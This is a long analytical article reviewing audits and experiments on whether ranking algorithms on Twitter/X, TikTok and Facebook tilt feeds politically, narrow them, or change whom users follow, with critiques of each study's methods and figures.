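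Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, every politician reaches a different 10% of users, so each party reaches 20%. Ranking doubles every politician's audience to 20%, an amplification of 100% for all four. If the first party's two politicians now reach the same people, the party still reaches 20%, so its amplification is zero. If the second party's two politicians reach different people, the party reaches 40%, so its amplification is 100%.

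The finding may therefore mean that ranking spread right-wing politicians' tweets across more people without giving the typical right-wing politician a larger boost. That would still matter in an election, but it is quite different from the popular reading that Twitter promoted conservatives.

This experiment has two further limits as evidence of a partisan tilt. First, the main results pool all the users in a country. The party figures could look the same if ranking had shown Conservative MPs to many more Conservative voters and to nobody else, which would narrow feeds on one side. Second, the experiment didn't hold follows fixed. Twitter assigned people at random in 2016 or when they joined, but by 2020 the ranked group had spent up to four years choosing whom to follow with ranking on, which may have affected their choices.

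Other features of the experiment probably made the differences look smaller than they were. People in the chronological group saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had retweeted, and some people in the ranked group had switched ranking off.

For news, the tilt was weaker. Huszár and colleagues used ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media to sort the outlets linked in about 100 million tweets by political leaning. By AllSides' ratings, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. By Ad Fontes' ratings, Twitter amplified the most left-wing outlets by only 10.5%, and the other categories differed little from one another. The two firms largely agree about which outlets are on the right, but Ad Fontes rates many left-leaning outlets as more neutral than AllSides does, so a tilt this small depends on which outlets are counted as left-wing.

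### The same accounts with ranking on and off

An auditor can hold the follow list constant by opening a simulated account's ranked and chronological feeds within minutes of each other. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos did this with eight Twitter accounts, in an audit described in Towards Data Science. According to Duskin and colleagues, the audit's results, published in 2021, showed that ranking brought in more sources, reduced tweets from bipartisan accounts and amplified niche accounts along partisan lines.

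In that audit, "bipartisan" meant having followers in both camps, so the apparent narrowing on both sides could partly reflect fewer tweets from very famous people, and not necessarily less moderate opinion.

In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, accounts that started with a left-leaning news source drifted towards the centre and began spreading more conservative content, while those that started with a right-leaning source stayed on the right. But all the accounts kept following new people, so the drift could have come from their growing networks.

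The audit by Duskin and colleagues is better evidence for a tilt. They recorded the first 50 tweets of each feed on 18 usable accounts twice a day between 2 and 25 November 2022, around the American midterm elections. The accounts never liked or shared anything. Author scores again run from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

Their regression takes the chronological feed of a left-leaning account as its starting point. Having a neutral follow network moved the average author 0.69 to the right, and having a right-leaning one moved it 1.54. Turning ranking on moved it 0.12 to the right, with a standard error of 0.01. Two smaller coefficients allow the effect of ranking to vary with the network, at −0.011 for neutral accounts and −0.045 for right-leaning ones. Adding the coefficients together gives the average author score for each kind of feed:

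| Follow network | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning (5 accounts) | −0.762 | −0.642 | +0.120 |
| Neutral (8 accounts) | −0.076 | +0.033 | +0.109 |
| Right-leaning (5 accounts) | +0.777 | +0.852 | +0.075 |

All three groups moved to the right. Twitter would produce a shift of 0.12 by replacing six left-leaning authors in every hundred with right-leaning ones, or twelve with neutral ones. The difference between having a left-leaning and a right-leaning network was about 13 times as large.

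Duskin and colleagues see this as evidence against the filter bubble, and the table supports their reading. The shifts for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts give a tilt of about +0.10 and a narrowing of about −0.02, where the negative sign means that ranking brought the two sides very slightly closer together. Left-leaning accounts saw a more mixed set of authors and right-leaning accounts a less mixed one, so whether people thought Twitter had put them in a bubble might well have depended on their party.

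The shift among left-leaning accounts may be partly due to a drop in political content. Ranking cut election-related tweets from 30.5% to 24.9% of their feeds, and apolitical authors score about zero, which would pull a left-leaning average to the right. This can't explain the shift among right-leaning accounts, because their average moved further from zero and ranking had no detectable effect on how much election content they saw.

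The left-leaning accounts' chronological feeds were further left than the accounts they followed, which averaged −0.65. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Ranking brought these feeds back to roughly the average of the follow lists, so for left-leaning accounts the shift looks more like a correction. But the right-leaning accounts' follow lists averaged +0.72, and ranking moved their feeds further right when the chronological versions were already to the right of that average.

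Ranking also raised politicians' share of tweets from 2.9% to 5.4%. The effect was largest for right-leaning accounts. For neutral accounts, the bias rating of the news outlets they saw links to moved from −0.44 to +2.16 on a scale from −10 to +10, although Duskin and colleagues point out that both figures fall within the range the raters call least biased.

### What explained the tilt in February 2023

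Elon Musk bought Twitter days before the midterm audit began. By the following February, the rightward tilt was also visible in real people's feeds. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed ranked and chronological feeds that other researchers had collected at the same time from 806 American users. They matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning users and counted how many of the 376 had seen each account. They labelled each account left- or right-leaning by which of these users followed it.

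Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. This was true in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A partisan tilt requires this pattern, which the party totals from 2020 couldn't establish.

Musk's account gained the most, going from 94 of the 376 users to 179. Right-leaning commentators such as Jack Posobiec and the Hodgetwins also made large gains. The satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the New York Times were among the accounts that declined.

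This list suggests that something other than party mattered, so Efstratiou and colleagues ran a regression on the change in audience for 2,667 accounts that at least three of the users followed. Accounts gained audience if they posted more agitating tweets, meaning ones that stir up conflict, and gained most if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Government and business accounts lost audience, as did accounts that posted a lot of links or political content. After controlling for these factors, being right-leaning made no difference.

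The ranking appeared to favor agitating tweets, which made up an average of 30% of right-leaning accounts' tweets, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics had played no part, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected.

Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom they attracted, not because of their politics as such.

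The controls explain why right-leaning accounts gained reach, but not why left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones in the same regression. The measure of agitation is also rough, since a language model applied it and one researcher checked it on 200 tweets.

Musk's attention could also be a cause of a partisan tilt rather than an alternative explanation. If a ranking promotes people close to the platform's most prominent account, and that account's owner mostly talks to one side, feeds will lean towards that side even though no part of the system refers to party.

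Efstratiou and colleagues also found that ranked feeds separated the parties less. They linked any two users who had seen the same account and measured how far the links stayed within a party. The figure fell from 0.15 in the chronological feed to 0.06 in the ranked one, where 0 means no sorting by party. Musk's account alone could explain much of this fall, because it links everyone who saw it, even people who may have seen few other accounts in common. Pairs among the 179 people who saw his account in the ranked feed make up 23% of all possible pairs, compared with 6% for the 94 who saw it in the chronological feed.

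*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) did find narrowing among other volunteers, at least on the left. For 51 far-left participants, ranking amplified tweets from far-left friends by 21.8%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. It also appeared to reduce tweets from right-leaning friends by 11.2%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. These volunteers had years of likes and replies for Twitter to learn from, while the accounts in the midterm audit had none. Ranking could plausibly tilt everyone's feed slightly to the right and also show active partisans more of the friends they agree with.

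### X during the 2024 election

For the 2024 election, Ye and colleagues focused on out-of-network posts. They collected 9.79 million posts between 2 October and 19 November, using left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and blank accounts.

Ye and colleagues listed the authors that the blank accounts, which followed nobody, saw most, and labelled those with a clear party or media affiliation:

| Authors the blank accounts saw most | Right-leaning share of exposure | Left-leaning share of exposure |
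|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

Among the top 20, right-leaning authors got 2.3 times as much exposure as left-leaning ones, and among the top 100 they got 1.5 times as much. This is the simplest evidence for the tilt, because whom users follow can't have caused it. But a ranking that favours popular posts would produce the same figures if the most popular political authors on X already leaned right.

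The balanced accounts weaken the case for a general tilt, because X recommended them a roughly even mix of left-leaning and right-leaning authors. The lean that new users saw may therefore have been a default that faded once they followed a few accounts.

For the partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues calculated how much more often each author appeared than in the balanced accounts' feeds:

amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

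Exposure is the weighted number of appearances per 1,000 posts. The amplification formula adds 1 to each exposure, so an author with an exposure of 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced feeds has an amplification of (2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Without the added ones it would be 100%, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from Twitter's experiment.

X showed both left- and right-leaning accounts more from their own side. Left-leaning accounts saw more of the former prosecutor Ron Filipkowski and the actor George Takei, and less of Elon Musk and the activist Charlie Kirk. Right-leaning accounts saw more of conservative commentators such as catturd2 and less of liberal ones. The authors X boosted were amplified by an average of 37% in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning feeds, so the narrowing was slightly stronger on the left.

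This comparison could not have detected a tilt, because if X had added the same right-leaning authors to everybody's feed, they would have appeared in the balanced feeds too and cancelled out. It also varies the follow lists, so it measures how X responds to follows. A supporter of the first position could fairly cite it as evidence that the accounts users follow affect even which strangers' posts they see.

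Ye and colleagues also measured how unequally X divided attention among authors, using the Gini coefficient:

*G* = Σ|*E*ᵢ − *E*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*² × mean exposure)

*E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ are the exposures of two authors, *n* is the number of authors, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. The coefficient is 0 if all authors get the same exposure and approaches 1 if one author gets all the exposure. Suppose three authors have an exposure of 1 and a fourth has 9. The differences add up to 48, the mean is 3, and *G* is 48 ÷ 96, or 0.5.

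The average on X was above 0.45. Exposure was most concentrated for right-leaning accounts, followed by balanced, left-leaning and blank ones. A right-leaning user therefore heard more from a few prominent voices, but not necessarily more from the right. Many of those voices were commentators and influencers. Ye and colleagues say X may have favoured them because it gives priority to paying subscribers.

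### TikTok during the same election

TikTok's For You feed depends much less on follows, so an auditor can train accounts on each party's videos in the same way and see whether the results are symmetrical. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this for 27 weeks, from 30 April to 11 November 2024, in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

Each week the researchers set up 21 new TikTok accounts on separate phones, with locations faked to New York, Texas or Georgia. To train the partisan accounts, they first had each one watch up to 400 videos from channels on one political side, for a minute each. After a day's pause, the accounts spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended, for up to ten seconds a video. Three accounts a week, all set to Georgia, received no training. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. The researchers had planned to require 500 recommended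 videos per run, but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts watched fewer than expected.

Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts. A video counted as Republican-aligned if it supported Republicans or attacked Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned if it did the reverse. Only 23% of the distinct videos had transcripts, but the political videos in a hand-labelled sample of the rest had a similar partisan balance.

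Republican-trained accounts saw about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-trained accounts (11.8% in the detailed results), and Democratic-trained accounts saw about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. These figures are probably percentage points, because 11.8 and 7.5 add up to 19.3, close to the overall skew of 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report. Averaged over the two groups, this skew puts the feed about 0.10 to the right of an even balance on a scale from −1 to +1.

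The 0.10 tilt on TikTok is about the same size as the tilt in the Twitter midterm audit, but the baselines differ. The Twitter audit compared each account's ranked feed with the same account's chronological feed. TikTok offered no chronological feed for comparison, so the 0.10 is a distance from perfect symmetry. It counts as an effect of ranking only if symmetrical training and a symmetrical supply of videos would otherwise have produced symmetrical feeds.

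Most of the difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic-trained accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican-trained accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. Both groups rarely saw videos praising the other party (2.9% and 2.3% of the time, respectively).

TikTok also narrowed both sides' feeds. Republican-trained and Democratic-trained accounts both saw more videos aligned with their own party than untrained accounts did, and the two groups' feeds moved further apart as the election approached. The partisan tilt stayed fairly stable even as the feeds diverged.

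Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. This is weak support because the survey asked about the period from March 2024 onwards, which included Donald Trump's victory, and pro-Trump videos may have become more common for everyone.

### Whether engagement explains the TikTok skew

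To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, Ibrahim and colleagues built models of a feed driven only by public engagement figures. For each week, one model sampled from the videos the accounts had seen up to then, giving videos with more likes a better chance of selection. Other models used plays, shares, comments, followers or combinations of these, and some favoured recent videos. The researchers repeated each draw 100 times and calculated the partisan balance.

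If popularity explained the skew, the models would have produced a figure near 0.2, but all of them fell well short and many leaned Democratic. The paper gives the number of models as 48 in the main text and 39 in the methods section. In a further check, the largest Republican advantage in public engagement would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

The models rule out popularity alone as the explanation. They are less informative about engagement as TikTok uses it, because only the company can see how long people watch each video. They also sample only from videos that TikTok had already recommended, and they ignore what each account had watched. A real ranking system predicts what a particular viewer will do, and a viewer who has just watched 400 Republican videos can respond very differently to two videos with the same number of likes.

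Democrats might also engage more with Republican videos than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would lead TikTok to show Democrats more opposing videos. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this using comments and found that Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of comments on Democratic videos, while Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of comments on Republican videos. The difference wasn't significant, and the Democratic share would have to be the higher one to support this explanation.

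### Unequal training and unequal supply

The training channels are a more serious problem. Ibrahim and colleagues matched them in pairs by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may classify someone who watches a senator's clips as interested in government, and someone who watches an independent commentator as a fan of commentators. It has a great many commentators to recommend, so the Republican training could have worked better for reasons unrelated to party.

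The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They checked that the two sets of training videos were similar in wording, election content and the comments they attracted, but those checks did not cover the kinds of people who made the videos. An auditor could test this by training accounts on videos by Republican officeholders and Democratic commentators to see whether the skew shrinks or reverses.

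TikTok may also have had more Republican material to recommend. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones. Among the top 50 on each side, the typical Republican channel had more followers and likes. A ranking that favored neither party would show everyone more Republican videos if it drew from such a pool. Republican-trained accounts would then see more content from their own party, and Democratic-trained accounts more from the opposing party, as the study found.

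These counts can't prove that supply was the cause, because the researchers found the channels among videos that TikTok had recommended. If the ranking favoured Republican channels, more of them would have turned up in the count. Separating supply from ranking would require a sample of political videos from across TikTok, collected without using its recommendations.

### A lean without a motive

*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a post about the TikTok project, says that the same researchers ran the YouTube audit that found a tilt to the left. Both results are hard to explain by the researchers expecting a rightward bias, or by ranking generally helping the right. The YouTube result is disputed, since Haroon and colleagues found the opposite.

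The TikTok researchers say they can't tell whether the company designed the skew, whether it emerged from the available videos, or both. The Twitter evidence has the same limit. Ranking can favour a party because its supporters post more provocative material, because its politicians attract likes from a wider range of people, or because the platform's owner likes to talk to them. A deliberate attempt to help that party could produce the same feeds.

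Differences in audience engagement can look like platform bias. Hazem Ibrahim, who was first author on the TikTok election audit, later examined claims of shadow banning, in which a platform quietly hides certain posts. In the material covered by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim, 2026), a more engaged audience explained the apparent bias better than suppression did.

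Code is more direct evidence of intent than feeds are, but it can also be ambiguous. The code that Twitter released in March 2023 contained labels for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Musk had written a tweet. A company could use such labels either to tilt its feed or to check it for a tilt. Efstratiou and colleagues think Twitter probably used them for testing.

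## The case that ranking changes whom people follow

An auditor who compares the same account's ranked and chronological feeds holds its follow list fixed. This works well if the user built the list without the platform's influence. But if the user found some of those accounts through ranking, posts from them appear in both feeds, and the comparison misses that part of the platform's influence.

A hypothetical Republican has never used a ranked feed, and her chronological feed is 30% conservative. If she spent the summer on the ranked feed, she would come across several conservative commentators and follow them. By autumn, her chronological feed would be 36% conservative and her ranked feed 38%. An auditor who copied her list of followed accounts in autumn would find a difference of 2 points between the feeds, although ranking had raised the conservative share of what she saw by 8 points.

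In the notation of the filter bubble claim, let *F*₀ be the list she would have without ranking and *F*₁ the list she has with it. Leaving out past engagement for brevity,

full effect = [*S*(*F*₁, ranked) − *S*(*F*₁, chronological)] + [*S*(*F*₁, chronological) − *S*(*F*₀, chronological)]

or 8 = 2 + 6. The first bracket is what an audit with a fixed follow list measures, as in the comparison of Twitter feeds during the 2022 midterms. The second is the effect through follows. To estimate it, researchers have to switch ranking on for some people at random and wait for them to follow new accounts.

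### Switching ranking on and off at random

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran such an experiment with 4,965 active American users of X recruited through the polling company YouGov (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned each person to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They didn't need X's cooperation because any user could pick either feed.

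Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using X's default ranked feed, and the other 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning ranking on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. In each case, they compared people who were switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

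Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. There were 784 of them at the start and 599 at the end. The language model Llama 3 then labelled the posts:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
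| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The biggest change was in the kind of source. Ranking cut posts from news outlets by more than half and showed more from entertainers and activists. It also favoured popular posts: those in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one.

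The political change was smaller. Among political posts, ranking raised the conservative share from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The shifts averaged about 3 points to the right and brought the two groups' feeds about 2 points closer together. For both groups, however, ranking promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, as it would in a filter bubble.

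### Whom people followed afterwards

At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. Of these, 556 had started on the chronological feed. Conservative accounts made up 11.7% of the lists of those who switched to ranking and 8.0% of the lists of those who didn't, a difference of 3.7 points with a margin of error from 0.5 to 7.0. (Gauthier and colleagues describe these figures as the likelihood of following any conservative account. The margin is too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome among 556 people, so they are more likely to be average shares of the list.)

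Political activists' share of the lists rose too, from 12.0% to 14.4%, and conservative activists accounted for the whole increase. The researchers found no significant change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed.

Only the conservative activists gained followers, even though ranking had shown people more activists from both sides, and in slightly larger numbers from the left. Exposure alone can't explain that difference. Perhaps liberal users already followed the liberal activists they liked, or perhaps the conservative activists were better at turning readers into followers. Either way, the new follows came from both ranking and choice, because X showed people accounts they hadn't been following and users followed only some of them.

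The estimated effect may also be too large. Participants who had been on the ranked feed all along had follow lists that were about 10% conservative. After seven weeks of ranking, the people who switched to it seem to have had a higher conservative share than people who may have used it for years. The two groups differ in other ways, so both results could be right, but the comparison suggests that the true effect is nearer the lower end of the margin of error.

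Gauthier and colleagues then measured how the new follows changed the chronological feed by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking with those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Conservative accounts made up roughly 24% of posts in the first group's feeds and 15% in the second's. The difference was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 15.5 points. The share of posts by conservative activists was 6.1 points higher in the first group. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way.

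This measures the second bracket of the equation in real users. Their follow lists changed by less than 4 points but their feeds changed by 9.0, possibly because a chronological feed gives the most room to accounts that post most often, and activists tend to post a lot. The change in feeds was also about three times the 2.9 points by which ranking directly raised conservative content, after the researchers adjusted for differences between users. If both estimates are right, an audit with fixed follow lists would have missed most of the effect of X's ranking on these users' feeds. But the first estimate counts posts by conservative accounts while the second counts posts with conservative content, and the low end of the first estimate's margin of error is no larger than the direct effect.

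The comparison also involved few people. If about a quarter of the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, it included about 145 people, or roughly 70 in each group.

The new follows also tilt toward conservative activists, but it isn't clear whether they narrowed anyone's feed. They would have made feeds more one-sided if Republicans accounted for most of them, and more mixed if Democrats did. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test reliably for differences between groups of users.

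### Why switching ranking off changed so little

Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed did not significantly change whom they followed. Conservative accounts made up 9.8% to 10.0% of the accounts they followed, whether they switched or stayed. The chronological feeds of people who switched contained no fewer posts by conservative accounts than those of people who stayed on the ranked feed.

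Political opinions followed the same pattern. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking were 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all such attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching ranking off did not produce a matching move to the left. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, it moved the index 0.02 standard deviations to the right, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

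Gauthier and colleagues propose that follows explain much of this asymmetry. When someone follows an activist they found through the ranked feed, the activist's posts also appear in their chronological feed. Switching ranking off then removes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow and restores chronological order, but it leaves the accounts that the person found most persuasive.

The same reasoning could explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political attitudes when they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Their participants had built their networks while using ranked feeds, and kept those networks during the experiment. On this view, the experiment shows that *removing* ranking for three months does little, but is much weaker evidence about whether ranking had an effect in the first place.

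Gauthier and colleagues point to two experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. Leaving reduced political polarisation in the 2018 experiment and appeared to reduce support for Trump in the 2020 one, although the effect on Trump support missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking, so leaving could plausibly have effects that a chronological feed doesn't. But they also lose everything else on Facebook, so these experiments only weakly support the idea that ranking changes whom people follow.

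The emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election could also explain why switching ranking off had no effect on attitudes there. Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes made the ranked feed an unusual comparison. This explanation is compatible with the one that ranking changes whom people follow, but the experiment on X makes it less necessary, because switching ranking off on X also had no effect on attitudes, with no known emergency changes.

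The explanation fits X better than it fits Facebook. People on X mostly follow strangers, whom they have to discover. On Facebook, many connections are relatives and old classmates, and ranking played little part in forming those connections. Facebook also recommends pages and groups, so the mechanism could still operate there, but nobody has tested it by turning on Facebook's ranking for people who had been using the site without it.

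The experiment on X also does not prove that the effect lasts because of the accounts people followed. People may keep an opinion after its source is gone, in which case turning ranking off would change nothing even if it also removed every account they had found through ranking. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that turned ranking off and removed those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues write only that the follows help to explain the asymmetry. The University of St. Gallen, where co-author Roland Hodler is a professor, drops that qualification in its summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), and states that the follows explain it.

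Timothy Graham, who studies social media at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that people kept their new following patterns after they switched back to the chronological feed. No participant went through that sequence. The people who switched ranking on still had it on when the experiment ended, and the people who switched it off had already built their lists. It is reasonable to infer from the second group that the first would have kept their new follows too, but Gauthier and colleagues did not observe this.

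### How far the result reaches

Gauthier and colleagues could measure the effect of switching ranking on only in the quarter of their sample who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. These users were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and more of them used X for hard news. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on such traits, but they acknowledge that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

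The result also applies to X's ranking as it was in 2023. X has since replaced that system, and some of the changes are directly relevant to follows. Nikita Bier, X's former product chief, said that X had made its prediction of replies count 15 times as much for friends' posts, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. If that leaves less room for strangers' posts, people will discover fewer new accounts through the feed, and the effect on follows may well be weaker than it was.

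Outside experts mostly praised the experiment and largely agreed on its limits. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra said its most important contribution was probably the idea that the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts users follow. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thought the effect came from engagement rather than any political leaning in the system. On his account, X promoted posts that got strong reactions, those posts happened to be more conservative in that setting, and users adjusted their follows accordingly. By that reasoning, the same ranking could push follows to the left in a country where the most engaging political accounts were on the left.

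Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, pointed out that the experiment covers only people who already used X often, so it can't show what ranking does to newcomers. This could matter a great deal, because a newcomer follows no one yet, and a few accounts found through ranking would make up most of the accounts they follow.

### Networks that grew from a single follow

Two audits of Twitter started with new accounts, and both provide some evidence against the third position. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, each of 15 accounts first followed one of five news sources, listed here from left to right politically: The Nation, The Washington Post, USA Today, The Wall Street Journal and Breitbart News. Each account then followed ten more accounts, chosen at random from the source's followers and the accounts the source followed. From July to December 2019, the 15 accounts liked,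 shared, followed and unfollowed at random, 20 to 30 times a day.

The first source an account followed still largely determined where it ended up, although accounts that began on the left drifted towards the centre. The accounts that started with Breitbart settled into dense networks whose members followed one another. One exception was an account that started with The Wall Street Journal, happened to follow CNN and ended up among mostly liberal accounts.

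To check whether Twitter's feed had caused this, the researchers compared the average leaning of the posts in each bot's feed with that of posts by the accounts it followed. The difference was mostly small. For the bots that started with Breitbart, the feed was slightly closer to the centre than the posts by the accounts they followed.

A network can therefore become one-sided even when its owner has no political preference and the feed contributes little. Other users had already sorted themselves politically, so an account moving among them stayed near where it started. This supports the first position, though the choices involved are mostly other people's.

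The bot study doesn't test ranking, however. The researchers collected the feeds through Twitter's interface for programmers, which didn't supply the personalised order, and they acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate ranking or Twitter's suggestions of accounts to follow. The people in the networks the bots explored had also been using a ranked feed for years. If ranking had helped to sort those people, it also affected what the bots encountered.

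Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested the suggestions directly with the 20 accounts from the midterm feed audit, half of which grew their lists from Twitter's suggestions and half from retweets by accounts they already followed. The researchers stopped each account when its list was as long as that of a typical real follower of the Senate candidate it had started with. They also collected the lists of 928 such followers, which gives a third column:

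| Accounts on the list from the candidate's side | Twitter's suggestions | Retweets by followed accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a Democrat | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Started with a Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

Lists built from Twitter's suggestions were the least one-sided for both parties, and the difference was very large for Republicans. Two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. Real followers' lists fell between those built by the two methods, as they might if people take some suggestions and find other accounts through friends.

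Ranking evidently didn't narrow people's follow lists through this feature in autumn 2022. Part of the reason may be that the feature suggested more popular accounts. For accounts that started with a Republican, the typical suggested account had about 232,000 followers, compared with 29,000 for the typical account found through retweets. Very popular accounts often have little to do with politics, and Duskin and colleagues labelled an account neutral if it rarely retweeted political figures. A follow list can therefore become less one-sided by adding musicians and athletes, without any more contact with the other party.

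The suggestions produced denser networks, in which more of the suggested accounts followed one another. Researchers often treat this density as a sign of an echo chamber, but these networks were also more politically varied.

Each figure for the simulated users comes from only four or five accounts, so a few early follows could have shifted the averages noticeably. The accounts also accepted every suggestion, which hardly anyone does, so the audit measured what the platform offers but not what people do with it. For example, if Twitter suggests three Republicans and three Democrats to a Republican who follows only the three Republicans, the new follows are entirely one-sided even though the suggestions were balanced.

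The effect of suggestions may also depend on whom an account already follows. Duskin and colleagues cite a simulation by other researchers in which suggestions contributed significantly to echo chambers only if the network was already well sorted. An account that follows a single senator isn't sorted yet, so its suggestions may be quite different from those shown to someone who already follows 300 Republicans.

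These results can be reconciled with the experiment on X because the studies examined different features. Duskin and colleagues studied a box of suggested accounts, while Gauthier and colleagues studied a feed of posts through which people could find accounts to follow. People will often come across activists in a feed that favours posts that get reactions, but they may not in a suggestion box that favours well-connected accounts. The experiment is stronger evidence that ranking changes whom people follow, because real people chose the accounts. The audits give good reason to doubt that ranking always shifts follows towards the user's own side.

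### Whether ranking changes what people write

An audit takes as given both whom users follow and what they post. Ranking may have shaped the posts too, if posters learn from it what spreads, as Clementson argued in November 2026.

Even a perfect version of the experiment on X would not detect this effect, because both groups drew on the same altered candidate pool. Clementson uses this point to interpret the conflicting experiments on Facebook and X. Both tested whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it, and a small effect on readers is compatible with a large effect on what is available to read.

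The argument is plausible, but direct evidence for it is thin. Clementson's article is a commentary, not an experiment. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that the audience's feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, but he bases this on his own model of supply and demand. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio use a mathematical model of a feedback loop between ranking and users' behaviour, and find that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. A model like this can show that the loop is possible, but not how strong it is on a real platform.

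Some evidence also suggests that posters would learn similar lessons without ranking. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* compared news posts on seven platforms. On all seven, including where no algorithm ranked the feed, a user's posts of lower-quality news got more engagement on average than the same user's posts of higher-quality news. Someone who posts for likes would therefore drift towards worse sources on a chronological platform too. Ranking might still speed this up by showing successful posts to many more people, but it doesn't account for the whole change in what people post.

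In the same comparison, partisan posts showed a different pattern. Conservative news got more engagement on platforms where most content was conservative, and liberal news got more where most content was liberal. If posters respond to that engagement, each platform's pool of posts will lean further towards its majority, and everyone on it will see more of that side, in chronological feeds as well as ranked ones.

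To measure how much ranking contributes, researchers would have to randomise the treatment of posters instead of readers. A platform could stop engagement from boosting the posts of a randomly chosen group of users for several months, then check whether those users begin to write differently from everyone else.

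## Which comparison separates the user's share from the platform's

Researchers who agree on what a feed contained can still disagree about how much of its one-sidedness came from ranking, because they compare the feed with different baselines. The three positions first diverge over the choice of baseline. People who credit users' choices tend to count the platform's response to follows and clicks as the user's doing. People who see a partisan tilt attribute to the platform whatever would disappear without ranking. People who think ranking changes whom users follow object to any baseline that uses current follow lists.

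### The chronological feed

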